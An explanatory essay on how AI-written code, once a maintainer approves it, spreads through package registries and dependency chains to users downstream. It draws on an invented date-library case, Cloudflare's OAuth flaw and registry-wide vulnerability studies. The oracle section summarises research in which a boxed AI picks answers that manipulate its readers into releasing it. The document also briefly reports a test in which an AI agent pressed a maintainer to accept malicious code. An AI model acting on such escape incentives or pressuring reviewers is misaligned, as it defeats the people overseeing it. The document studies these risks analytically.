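# How AI-Written Code Spreads After It Is Merged into Shared Software

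## From an answer someone reads to code that runs for strangers

People build most software out of other people's software. A banking app or a web browser contains some code its own programmers wrote and much more from outside projects, many of which volunteers run. When one of those projects accepts a change, the change runs in every program that adopts it, on the devices of people who have never heard of the project. Programmers have worked this way for decades, but AI models now write a large and growing share of the changes. A person usually approves this AI-written code (code whose text a model mostly produced, whether or not a person edited it) before it goes in, and everyone who later receives the code relies on that one approval.

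### A date function on its way to a phone

In an invented but ordinary case, a volunteer maintains a *library*, a bundle of code for other programs to use. Hers converts text such as "April 3, 2026" into dates that a computer can sort and do sums with. Users have complained that it fails on dates with slashes, so she asks a language model for a fix, and the model writes a new function of about forty lines.

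The function arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code that people can review line by line before it goes in. She reads it. Automated tests run the function on a few hundred dates with known answers, and repeat the old tests to check for a *regression* (something that worked before a change and fails after it). Everything passes, and she presses the button to *merge* the change, which adds it to the project's main code. Her decision to allow this is the *merge approval*. In some projects the approval is a standing rule that someone wrote months ago, such as "merge if the tests pass", and the merge happens automatically.

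Nobody else has the function yet. To share it, she publishes a release with a new *version number*, 2.4.1. By a widespread convention, the first number goes up when a release may break programs that relied on the previous one, the second when it adds a feature, and the third when it only fixes bugs. The release goes to a *registry*, a public store from which programmers' tools download libraries by name (the main ones are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python).

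Another volunteer publishes a calendar widget, a grid on which people tap a day, and the widget needs the date library. A British pharmacy chain builds the widget into its app. The widget is a *direct dependency* of the app because the app's own code names it, and the date library is a *transitive dependency* because it arrives through the widget. The maintainer in Ohio is *upstream* of the pharmacy, and the pharmacy and its customers are *downstream* of her. The people at the pharmacy may not know that her library exists. She has no list of who uses it, so she can only guess at her change's *reach*, the number of programs or installations that would receive the change.

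The widget's author asked for any version of the date library from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0, so version 2.4.1 qualifies without anyone choosing it. The pharmacy's *lockfile* delays it for a while, because that file records the exact dependency versions the app uses until someone refreshes it. Some companies also keep a *release cooldown*, which means they install no new version until it has been public for a set time. One Tuesday a programmer refreshes the lockfile and takes in thirty-odd new versions at once. The *build pipeline*, which automatically downloads the dependencies, assembles the app and tests it, finishes without an error. The pharmacy's website changes within the hour, because the company practises *continuous deployment*, in which merged changes go to running systems automatically, without a separate human decision for each release. The phone app goes out more slowly,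 by *staged rollout*. One customer in a hundred, the *canary* group, gets it first, and the rest follow if no problem shows. None does, and overnight a phone in Leeds installs the update while its owner is asleep.

Her next prescription is due on 03/04/2026, which in Britain means 3 April. Nothing in the text shows which number is the month, so the function defaults to the American order and the app now shows 4 March.

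The canary group raised no alarm because nothing crashed. A wrong date also doesn't get a *CVE*, a public, numbered record of a known software vulnerability. If the fault had let an attacker in, somebody would probably have filed one, and downstream programmers who watch those records could have learned which version to drop.

Only one person in this chain read the function to decide whether it was right. It was right for her, because in Ohio 03/04 means the fourth of March. The programmer who refreshed the lockfile made a decision about thirty version numbers, and the owner of the phone made none. The same forty lines would have spread the same way if a human had written them. AI-assisted changes to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and to the file-copying tool rsync have spread this way in practice.

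### The oracle and its reader

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long discussed a design that seems to need a person to act on its output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, strong AI might come in several "castes", including the *oracle*, which only answers questions. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for a very narrow set of questions. Bostrom compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out commands, and the sovereign, which acts on aims of its own. An oracle affects the world only when someone reads its answer and acts on it, and that person can first think it over, ask a colleague, or reject the answer. This is *human mediation*, a human decision between an AI system's output and its effects, and part of the oracle's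 safety was supposed to come from it.

Having a person read an AI's answers gives only partial protection, because the reader can also let the AI out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is perfectly boxed but still affects the world through its answers. The paper's model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one of the outputs is a message that would eventually lead its readers to release it. Escape earns the highest reward, so a sufficiently intelligent oracle picks that message.

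They offer two remedies. A *low-bandwidth* oracle may choose only from a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe, at the extreme "yes" or "no". A *counterfactual* oracle gains nothing from readers. With some small probability an "erasure" happens: nobody ever sees the answer o, and an automatic system waits for the true value F and pays the oracle a score S(F, o) for its accuracy. In every other case the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads a word. The whole reward is

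R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. With a suitable scoring rule the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

That last condition matters because an answer can change the thing it is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, and made the public forecasts partly self-fulfilling. A company with a public forecast earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast, so one heading for a profit of 6 with a public forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the public ones. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still counts this effect, which it calls performativity, among the basic difficulties with oracles.

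The low-bandwidth design doesn't work when the answer is a program, because forty lines of code carry far more information than a "yes" or "no", and nobody has a list of functions that are safe on every phone. The counterfactual design might survive in some form. For example, an automatic judge could score unread code on hidden tests, which would remove a model's incentive to fool the reviewer. That would not help the woman in Leeds, because the function contained an ordinary mistake of a kind that the maintainer in Ohio was badly placed to notice, and nobody was trying to manipulate the maintainer.

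The person who reads an oracle's answer decides whether to act on it. A maintainer who merges AI-written code makes that decision for everyone downstream who runs it. An oracle's answer can also affect people who never saw it, such as the patients of a doctor who asked about a drug, but the doctor decides again for each patient and can withhold the drug from one with bad kidneys. Merged code gets that kind of attention once, when the maintainer reviews it, and can then run a million times without anyone judging whether it suits the case.

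Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about combinations applies to shared software better than their remedies do. They warn that two messages may each be safe alone but dangerous together. Because they fear that two oracles might collude, they would settle one oracle's reward before running the next. In software, the same danger can arise without collusion, because developers routinely combine pieces written by people who have never met. The maintainer approved her function without having seen the calendar widget or the pharmacy.

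### How much code models now write

Google and Anthropic have published the best-known figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* on 22 April that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He did not say whether Google counts lines or changes, or how it treats a line that a model suggested and an engineer rewrote. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) repeated the figure on 21 October. A day later, Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported Pichai's view that the percentage has lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, so the company may not publish a newer figure.

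Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. This figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, and it was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its attribution has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the higher figure on a podcast, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*.

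Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models in question, and neither represents the industry. Thubron lists the claims of nine other firms, from 20 to 30% at Microsoft up to 84% at the financial company Chime, and warns that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to any work with AI assistance. EconoTimes reports that the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure is based on people's impressions of their own work, and it is unknown how much of the code was only assisted by AI.

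Outsiders can count some of the AI-written code in public projects, many of which are hosted on GitHub. They look for marks left by a *coding agent*, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own. These marks include account names, credit lines in *commits* (saved sets of changes), and settings files. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (stores of a project's code and history). It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching only for the agent's account name, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Other tools rarely leave marks in commits. GitHub Copilot had its settings file in 92,276 projects but left traces in under 0.5% of commits.

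When people paste code from a chat window, they commit it under their own names, so any count of the marks that AI tools leave on commits is a minimum. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI generated 29 to 30% of the Python functions by American contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. Yet Khosravani and Mockus found no commits by Claude Code or the other agents of the 2025 wave in their snapshot from December 2024.

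With that in mind, the newest count comes from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). Of 1,990 recent public pull requests in its sample at the end of November, 17.8% carried an agent's mark. Of all public pull requests in October across the 32 programming languages that Amplifying tracks, 30.1% did. Chance would shift a random sample of that size by less than two points either way, so the gap probably comes from which repositories went into each count. Agents, then, openly sign somewhere between a sixth and a third of new public pull requests, and the true share is higher by an amount that nobody has pinned down. (A share of pull requests is also not a share of lines, since one request may change a comma and the next ten thousand lines.)

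Rojas (2026) gives a higher figure in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, citing GitHub's annual report for the claim that agents started over 40% of all pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figure is second-hand, so it deserves some caution, and it may include private repositories, which outside counters cannot see.

Many public repositories have no downstream users, though. The most relevant figure for projects like the date library comes from AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), which covers about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, classes as critical. The share of pull requests there with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. At that rate of growth, the 10% figure is surely out of date.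 In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found signs of coding agents in 72 to 76% of projects that began after August 2025, against 26 to 33% of older ones. Some of those newer projects will soon become other people's dependencies, which will raise the AI-written share of the code that runs downstream even if established projects don't change their habits.

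The total is growing along with the share. GitHub received roughly a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) followed regular contributors to leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code each submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Someone has to approve all of this code, and some of it gets less review than the forty lines that the maintainer in Ohio read. Amplifying looked at 268 agent pull requests merged into public projects in August 2026, excluding personal repositories with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them.

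## What approval at merge covers and what it leaves open

Even a reviewer who reads the change sees only some of the facts that determine whether it is safe. The pull request page shows the changed lines and a few lines around them, the results of the project's automated tests, and a description of the change's purpose. The reviewer can also open the rest of the code and usually knows the project's history. This is enough for a competent reviewer to catch a loop that stops one step early or a function that doesn't match its description.

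The maintainer in Ohio could not see how other people's programs call her function, what data they pass to it, or what settings and hardware they run it on. She also could not know what would change later. The widget's author might start passing it dates from old spreadsheets next year, and she herself might later rewrite a neighbouring function in a way that makes this one wrong. Good maintainers try to anticipate such things, but a pull request gives them little information about them.

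### Hyrum's law

Programmers have long tried to limit how much a reviewer needs to know. A library's *interface* (or API) is the set of functions that other programs may call, and its documentation works like a contract. For example, the documentation may specify that a function takes text in certain forms and returns a date. In principle, the maintainer may change anything the contract doesn't cover, and the reviewer only has to check that the contract still holds.

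Users come to rely on many behaviours that nobody promised them. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright. They write that, given enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". An observable behaviour is anything a calling program can detect, including speed, the wording of an error message, and bugs.

One example is the hash-based set, a common way of storing a collection that keeps items in whatever order makes them quick to find. If apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant are put in, durian may come out first. Most programmers know that they shouldn't rely on the order, but some programs do, so a maintainer who makes the set faster can break them even though the order was never guaranteed. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to stop people relying on it, and according to Google, some code now uses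 the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers. Experts make the same mistake. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (MaskRay, 2026) describes compilers (the tools that turn source code into runnable programs) whose output depends on the order in which a sorting routine happens to leave equal items.

The law is a rule of thumb. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) covers 21 libraries and 3,061 programs that use them, and for most of the libraries the average program uses less than 40% of the interface. The finding is consistent with the law because different programs use different parts, and with enough programs the parts can add up to the whole. So a small change in behaviour will often affect only a few users, and the reviewer can't tell which ones.

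A change to a shared library sometimes affects many of the programs that use it. Montandon and colleagues, cited in *Who Broke Me?* (2026), found that changes to default values in Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning, affected 35% of the programs they analysed. A default value is what a function uses when the caller doesn't specify one. *Who Broke Me?* also cites Kong and colleagues, who found that changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that npm maintainers had marked as such.

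*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) points out that even repairs can do harm, because some users depend on the faulty behaviour. If a British website had quietly swapped day and month to compensate for the Ohio function, correcting the function would make the website's dates wrong. All of this applies to human-written changes as much as to AI-written ones.

### One check for a thousand people

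A simple example with invented numbers shows what people gain and lose when one person checks for everybody. In it, a language model gives the same defective answer to 1,000 people, who each check it before acting on it. Each person has a 30% chance of missing the defect, independently of the others. About 300 people miss it and are harmed, and this total typically varies by 14 or so. The chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.3 to the power of 1,000, a decimal with more than 500 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

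Now one expert checks on behalf of all 1,000 and misses the defect only 5% of the time. The average falls to 50 harms, but in any single run either nobody is harmed or all 1,000 are, depending on whether the expert catches the defect.

| | 1,000 separate checks | One expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check misses the defect | 30% | 5% |
| Average number of harms | 300 | 50 |
| Chance of no harm at all | practically zero | 95% |
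| Chance of more than 350 harms | about 0.03% | 5% |
| Chance of 1,000 harms | practically zero | 5% |

A single check can therefore lower the average harm but make each failure affect everyone. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse it is when many people fail together. If damage is just the number of people affected, the 1,000 separate checkers lead to six times as much damage on average as the expert. If damage grows with the square of that number, perhaps because neighbours in the same trouble can't help each other, the expert is still better, with an average damage of 50,000 against about 90,000. If it grows with the cube, the separate checkers are better. A total failure does have the practical advantage that people tend to notice it sooner.

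The separate checkers probably look better here than they would in practice. Most users can't read code, and most of those who can won't check it. If only one person in ten checks, 930 are harmed. Real people also don't make mistakes independently. If a plausible answer fools everyone in 30% of cases and no one in the rest, the average is still 300 harmed, but the chance that all 1,000 are harmed rises to 30%.

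For a merged change that may or may not contain a defect, the general form is

expected harm = P(defect) × P(missed) × reach × share of users who trigger it

where P(missed) is the chance that a defect, once present, gets past the check. Take a 2% chance of a defect, a 5% chance of missing it, a reach of one million and a defect that one user in 1,000 triggers (all invented). The expected harm is one person per change. Behind that mild average, 999 changes in 1,000 harm nobody and the remaining one harms 1,000 people.

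The factors in the formula are correlated. Tests will usually catch a defect that every user triggers, but may miss one that only a British date triggers. Multiplying an average miss rate by an average share of users would therefore understate the damage from defects that are both hard to see and common downstream, so it is safer to calculate the harm separately for each kind of defect. The formula also gives harm per change, so total harm grows with the number of changes. If defects grow in step with the 183% rise in code that Bodkin and colleagues measured, reviewers would have to cut the share of defects they miss to about a third of its earlier level to keep total harm constant.

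Adding more checks can reduce the number of defects that get through, but how much depends on how often the checks miss the same defects. If two checks each miss 10% of defects and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. In general, the chance that both miss a defect is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. That second chance can be close to 100%, in which case the two checks together still miss nearly 10% of defects.

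Suppose that of 100 defects, 80 are visible in the changed lines and 20 depend on something outside the project. A reviewer who misses a tenth of the visible defects and all of the others lets 28 through. A second reviewer of equal skill would catch most of the remaining visible defects but none of the other 20, leaving about 21. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, only about 8 would remain. Even a hundred more people reading only the changed lines would leave the same 20. An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistaken assumption as the model that wrote the code.

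### The check that Cloudflare's reviewers missed

Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, published a library called workers-oauth-provider in early 2025. OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "connect your calendar", lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password, so a mistake in OAuth code can give strangers access to people's accounts. Cloudflare disclosed that Claude wrote most of the library, and said that security experts had reviewed every line and compared it with the published standards. Kenton Varda, the engineer who started the project, had expected terrible code that he could laugh at, but changed his mind when he saw it. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, Varda estimated that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or perhaps months by hand.

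The flaw was in an early step of the login. The app sends the user's browser to a login server with the app's name and a *redirect URI*, the web address where the server should send the user back. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code, which the app trades for access to the account. An attacker can make a link that carries a legitimate app's name but the attacker's own address. The server therefore has to check the address against the list the app registered before it sends anything. Cloudflare's library checked it only later, when someone traded in the code.

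Cloudflare disclosed the flaw on 30 April 2025. It supplied the text for *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and described the missing check there as a basic, well-known requirement and by far the more important of the two. Cloudflare wrote that the library's author had thought about the requirement a lot while designing the library, and that "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". The flaw's severity score was 6.0 out of 10.

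Cloudflare's account of its review may well be accurate. Reviewers can read every line and still overlook a missing one, because to notice it they have to remember the whole standard and look for each requirement in the code. The tests didn't cover the missing check either. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, an entry in a security company's database, the fix added the check along with a test that checks that an unregistered address is refused. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* (2026) lists a second flaw from the same day, which let attackers get around another OAuth safeguard, and gives it a severity of 9.8.

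The reviewers also could not have determined from the library alone whether the attack on the redirect address would work. It works only if the application built on the library automatically approves an app that the user has approved before. The library leaves that choice to the application's developers, and many choose automatic approval, according to Cloudflare.

The reviewers also could not have known how widely the library would be used. npm showed 58,763 weekly downloads in July 2025, and by May 2026 DepScope's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider* showed 479,614. Downloads overstate the number of users because build pipelines fetch the same library repeatedly, and these downloads came after the fix. Still, most of the library's users had not yet adopted it when the reviewers checked the code in early 2025.

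It is hard to tell how much the AI was to blame for the omission. Cloudflare itself describes it as a well-known mistake, so people also make it without AI, and there is no handwritten version of the library by the same engineers for comparison. The case is better evidence about the limits of review. The reviewers missed the omission even though they had expert knowledge and a published standard to check the code against, and Varda, at least, began as a sceptic. Most AI-written pull requests are not guaranteed review under such favourable conditions.

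### Whether merge approval is mediation

On one view, a competent maintainer who approves a change mediates on the users' behalf, just as with human-written code. People rely on experts to inspect bridges and medicines, and the invented thousand did much better with an expert than on their own. Maintainers do stop bad code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which a real maintainer refused malicious code that an AI agent had pushed them to accept. Open-source projects are also writing this view into their rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their new policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure and an accountable human.

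That argument assumes that somebody competent looked. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public projects with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61% of them. This sounds damning until one compares like with like. In projects that had both kinds, 29% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones had no recorded review. Their counts also imply that a human took part in the recorded review of about 30% of all the agent pull requests in those projects, and about 31% of the human ones. (People also look at code without leaving a record.)

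Agent and human pull requests differed more in the kind of attention they got than in the amount. Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. The remaining comments include many that are just "thanks" or "looks good to me", so not all of them involved inspecting the code either.

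Other evidence is mixed. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code, possibly because they examined it more closely or because it needed more work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports conflicting findings on whether projects accept agents' pull requests more or less often than humans'. Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found that developers modify agent code less often than human code after it is merged, but more of those modifications are corrections.

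The phrase "just as with human-written code" also leaves out a difference in authorship. When one person writes a change and another reviews it, two people have thought about it. When an agent writes it, the person who gave the instructions may have read every line or none. If they read none, the reviewer is the only person who has read the code. Projects can compensate by reviewing agent code more strictly, but the figures from Duma and colleagues suggest that on average they haven't.

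A critic could object that the maintainer's approval isn't mediation for people who neither saw nor chose the change. Unlike an oracle's reader, the woman in Leeds had no chance to refuse it, and she had no part in the maintainer's decision. The objection seems right about consent, and better review upstream wouldn't give her a choice. But it applies equally to human-written code and to nearly everything else people use without inspecting. If any human decision along the way counts as mediation, the Ohio approval does too, even though someone else made it.

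The objection is weaker as a point about safety, since showing the forty lines to the woman in Leeds would have done little to protect her. But she had local knowledge that could have helped. If the app had shown her how it read the date on her prescription and asked whether that was right, she would have known at once that 03/04 meant April. The objection is therefore strongest where each user knows something that no reviewer could know, and where the software could ask a question the user can answer.

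Mediation can also be seen as spread over several later decisions, and Cloudflare's flaw fits this description quite well. Other developers chose to adopt a library labelled as a beta and decided whether their applications would approve returning apps automatically. After the disclosure, they had to update their servers to version 0.0.5, the fix given in OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database that lists no workaround. Each of these decisions affected whether a user's account was at risk, and Cloudflare's reviewers could not make any of them.

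Later decisions can also be worth more than another look at the pull request, because the people who make them have different information. In the example with 100 defects, a second reviewer upstream left about 21. Suppose that the second check is instead a downstream tester who finds only half of the 20 outside defects and none of the visible ones. That leaves 18, so a mediocre check in the right place beats a very good one that repeats the first. (It protects only that tester's own users, and every other company has to do its own testing.)

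Many later decisions are made without looking at the change. The pharmacy's programmer accepted thirty-odd version numbers because the build finished without an error, and *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) cites evidence that the tests in programs that use a library are often too weak to detect changes in its behaviour. People downstream may also check less because they believe that someone upstream checked thoroughly, so they will tend to miss the same defects. Staged rollouts and other checks after the merge can make up for some of this missing scrutiny. A later decision counts as mediation to the extent that the person making it could have noticed the problem and refused the change, so the pharmacy's lockfile refresh barely counts.

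## How a merged change travels through dependency chains

A programmer who uses a library usually specifies a range of acceptable versions, rather than one exact version, in a *project file*, which lists her program's direct dependencies. A *package manager*, the tool that downloads libraries from a registry, later picks a version from that range. Programmers call this step *version resolution*, and it is how the date library's new release got from Ohio to Britain without anyone choosing it.

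### Version resolution, step by step

Suppose program A uses library B, which uses library C. A's project file accepts B at ^1.2.0. In npm's notation, the caret allows any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. B's project file accepts C at ~2.3.0. The tilde is stricter and allows only versions from 2.3.0 up to, but not including, 2.4.0. By convention, updates within that range are bug fixes. B's newest release is 1.4.2 and C's is 2.3.4. C's maintainer now merges an AI-written change and publishes it as 2.3.5.

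Suppose somebody installs A on a new computer that day, without a lockfile. The package manager reads A's project file, looks up the published versions of B and picks the highest one within the range, 1.4.2. It then reads the project file that came with B 1.4.2 and does the same for C. The highest version between 2.3.0 and 2.4.0 is now 2.3.5, so the new code arrives on the day of its release. The programmers of A and B wrote the two ranges before C 2.3.5 existed, perhaps years earlier, and none of them has made a decision about the new version.

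npm doesn't always fetch the newest version, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, explain. If a suitable copy already sits higher up in the program's folders, npm reuses it. Had A's own project file also asked for C at exactly 2.3.1, B would have shared that older copy, and the AI-written change would not have reached A at all.

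If A has a lockfile that lists B 1.4.2 and C 2.3.4, every computer that installs from it gets C 2.3.4, even after newer versions of C come out. When a developer refreshes the lockfile, npm resolves the ranges again and picks up C 2.3.5. That one decision also brings in newer versions of any other packages that have them within range, which is how the date library reached the pharmacy. A lockfile that B's developers keep for their own work doesn't protect A, because npm uses only the top-level program's lockfile.

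Some teams use an *update bot* to refresh the lockfile. This program checks the registry and opens a pull request when a dependency has a new release. A team can also let the bot merge its own pull requests when the tests pass. C 2.3.5 then enters A's lockfile within hours or days, and a person looks at it only if a test fails. The team approved automatic merging as a general rule before C's maintainer had asked a model for anything. This setup removes most of the delay that the lockfile provided, unless the team adds a release cooldown.

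B's maintainer may also have copied C's code into B's own files, a practice called *vendoring*. Release 2.3.5 then doesn't reach B's users until the maintainer copies in the new code and publishes it, say as B 1.4.3. The maintainer has to decide whether to take this particular change, which gives a second person an occasion to read it. After that, the range ^1.2.0 lets B 1.4.3 into A like any other release. A's lockfile doesn't include C, however, so a tool that compares names and versions with a list of known vulnerabilities can miss the copy. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identifies 39 Python packages that ship their own copy of a vulnerable compiled library and whose Python code can reach the vulnerable function.

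| How A gets C's code | What A receives | Human decisions downstream of C |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh install without a lockfile | 2.3.5 at once | None about 2.3.5 |
| Lockfile | 2.3.4 until someone refreshes the file | One, covering every version that changed |
| Bot that merges its own proposals | 2.3.5 once A's tests pass | None about 2.3.5, only the standing rule |
| C's code copied into B | The old copy until B's maintainer replaces it | One or two by B's maintainer (to copy and to publish), then whatever A does with B's new release |

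C's maintainer has made up to three decisions before any of this starts: to merge the change, to publish it, and to number the release 2.3.5. If she had numbered it 2.4.0, the tilde in B's project file would have excluded it, and B's maintainer would have had to widen the range before A could receive it. C's maintainer's judgement about whether her change is only a bug fix therefore partly determines whether anyone downstream gets to make a decision about it. That judgement is unreliable because programs may depend on behaviour that she never thought of as part of the library (Hyrum's law).

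### Why a few packages reach so many programs

Resolving every program in a registry produces a *resolved graph*, in which an arrow runs from each package to every package it received as a direct dependency. The reach of C is then the set of programs from which some path of arrows leads to C:

reach(C) = {P : the resolved graph contains a path P → … → C}

The size of this set is the number of programs that contain C. A program counts once even if twenty paths lead from it to C. For a particular release such as 2.3.5, the set contains only the programs that resolved to that release, so it starts small and grows as people reinstall and refresh.

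C's reach can become very large because it includes the reach of everything that uses C. Imagine that only three libraries name C in their project files, but one is a web framework that 50,000 programs use. C's reach is then at least 50,000, though its maintainer may know of only the three libraries. Several popular frameworks often depend on the same small general-purpose tool because it does one job that many larger libraries need. Programmers also tend to choose libraries that others already use, which increases the reach of whatever the popular ones depend on.

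Liu and colleagues list the flaws that had spread furthest through npm by the end of 2020. A flaw in set-value, a small utility, was in the dependency trees of 948,208 versions of 73,947 libraries. Another in lodash, a collection of everyday functions, was in the trees of 867,148 versions. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) cites two older studies on the effect of removing a single package. Kikas and colleagues found that one removal could affect more than 30% of the projects in a registry. Chowdhury and colleagues found that removing one package so small that they classed it as trivial could affect up to 29% of npm.

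### Vulnerable packages across whole registries

Researchers have mostly studied the spread of merged code by following known vulnerabilities, because public records list the affected versions. Liu and colleagues did this for nearly all of npm, matching 815 CVEs against a snapshot from the end of 2020 that holds 10.9 million versions of 1.15 million libraries. Installing every version would have taken far too long, so they wrote a program that simulates npm's installation rules, including the reuse of copies already present. Excluding dependency trees it couldn't calculate, the program reproduced 91% of real installations exactly, compared with 53% for an existing tool that skipped some of the rules.

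Only 14,651 versions, about 0.1% of the total, contained one of the flaws in their own code, but 2.7 million, or 25%, had one somewhere in their dependency trees. Of the 294 vulnerable libraries that other packages depended on, 103 had a flaw in their latest version, which is the version most new installations get from npm. Always choosing the newest version should still help when newer releases are safer, as they often are, but it does not avoid every flaw.

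A published version never changes, so if A 1.0.0 has a different tree this year from last year, the difference comes entirely from releases further upstream. The researchers took 53,541 versions, mostly of popular or well-connected libraries, and rebuilt their trees from the day of release onwards, nearly 11 million trees in all. The share of these versions with a publicly known vulnerability in their trees rose from 19% at release to 34% at the end of the period. Much of that rise came from people discovering flaws that were already in the trees, since about 93% of the flaws had entered a tree before anyone published them.

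The same mechanism also removes flaws. In 60% of cases, a later upstream release removed the vulnerability from the tree, after an average of 371 days, and the developers of the program at the top didn't have to do anything. The other 40% were still there at the end. The paths that remained vulnerable were about twice as likely as the others to include a project file that required one exact version of a dependency, which blocks both bad releases and fixes. These results describe the trees a fresh install would produce. Programs with old lockfiles would have received both the flaws and the fixes later.

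*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study led from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers drew 1.5 million names at random from a September 2023 list of npm packages and dropped about 400,000 that had disappeared or were only stubs. For the remaining 1,077,946, they took the default version, looked up its full dependency network in a Google database, and checked every package in that network for known vulnerabilities. They found that 61.30% of the packages have at least one dependency, and that 21.60% of all the packages, or about a third of those with dependencies, have a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network.

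Liu and colleagues had found 16% for the latest versions of libraries in 2020. The difference doesn't prove npm got worse, because the CSIRO researchers matched against nearly twice as many CVEs.

They also found that 23 CVEs made up half of the 2.15 million vulnerability instances across all the networks. The most frequent CVE accounts for 8.3% of the instances, but it appears in 24,882 packages, or about seven instances per package. Counting by instance therefore somewhat overstates how much fixing the most frequent flaws would help. Removing the top 20 would eliminate 47% of the instances, but about five in six of the affected packages would still have some other known vulnerability.

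Java shows the same contrast between a package's own code and its dependencies. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) covers about 4.1 million releases in Java's main registry. Only 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, but another 46.8% had one through their dependencies. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) reports 62.89% for the latest Java releases, although it followed dependencies only three levels deep. The figures probably differ because the studies counted different releases and vulnerabilities, so neither should be treated as a fixed rate for Java.

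Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much code dependency resolution brings in. They studied 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems, from data pipelines to model servers, and included only projects whose use in production they could document. The projects name 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve transitively to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for each line in the projects.

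Few companies would run all 48 projects, and the count includes every line of each package, used or not. But it leaves out anything that the projects' C and C++ dependencies themselves depend on, so in that respect it is too low. The study is about AI systems, but it does not report how much of this code a model wrote.

### Code that arrives but never runs

All the vulnerability counts so far treat a program as affected if the faulty package is anywhere in its dependency tree. This overstates the danger, because a program can contain a package without calling the faulty function. If the pharmacy's calendar widget used the date library only to print the names of months, the mistake about slashes would have reached the phone in Leeds but had no effect.

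Researchers test for this with *reachability analysis*. They build a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others, and search it for a path from the program's own code to the faulty function. Mir and colleagues did so for 3 million versions of Java packages released between September 2021 and September 2022. To identify the faulty functions, they checked which functions each vulnerability's fix had changed. They then joined each package's call graph to those of all its direct and transitive dependencies and searched for paths to the faulty functions. The analysis took about two months on a large server.

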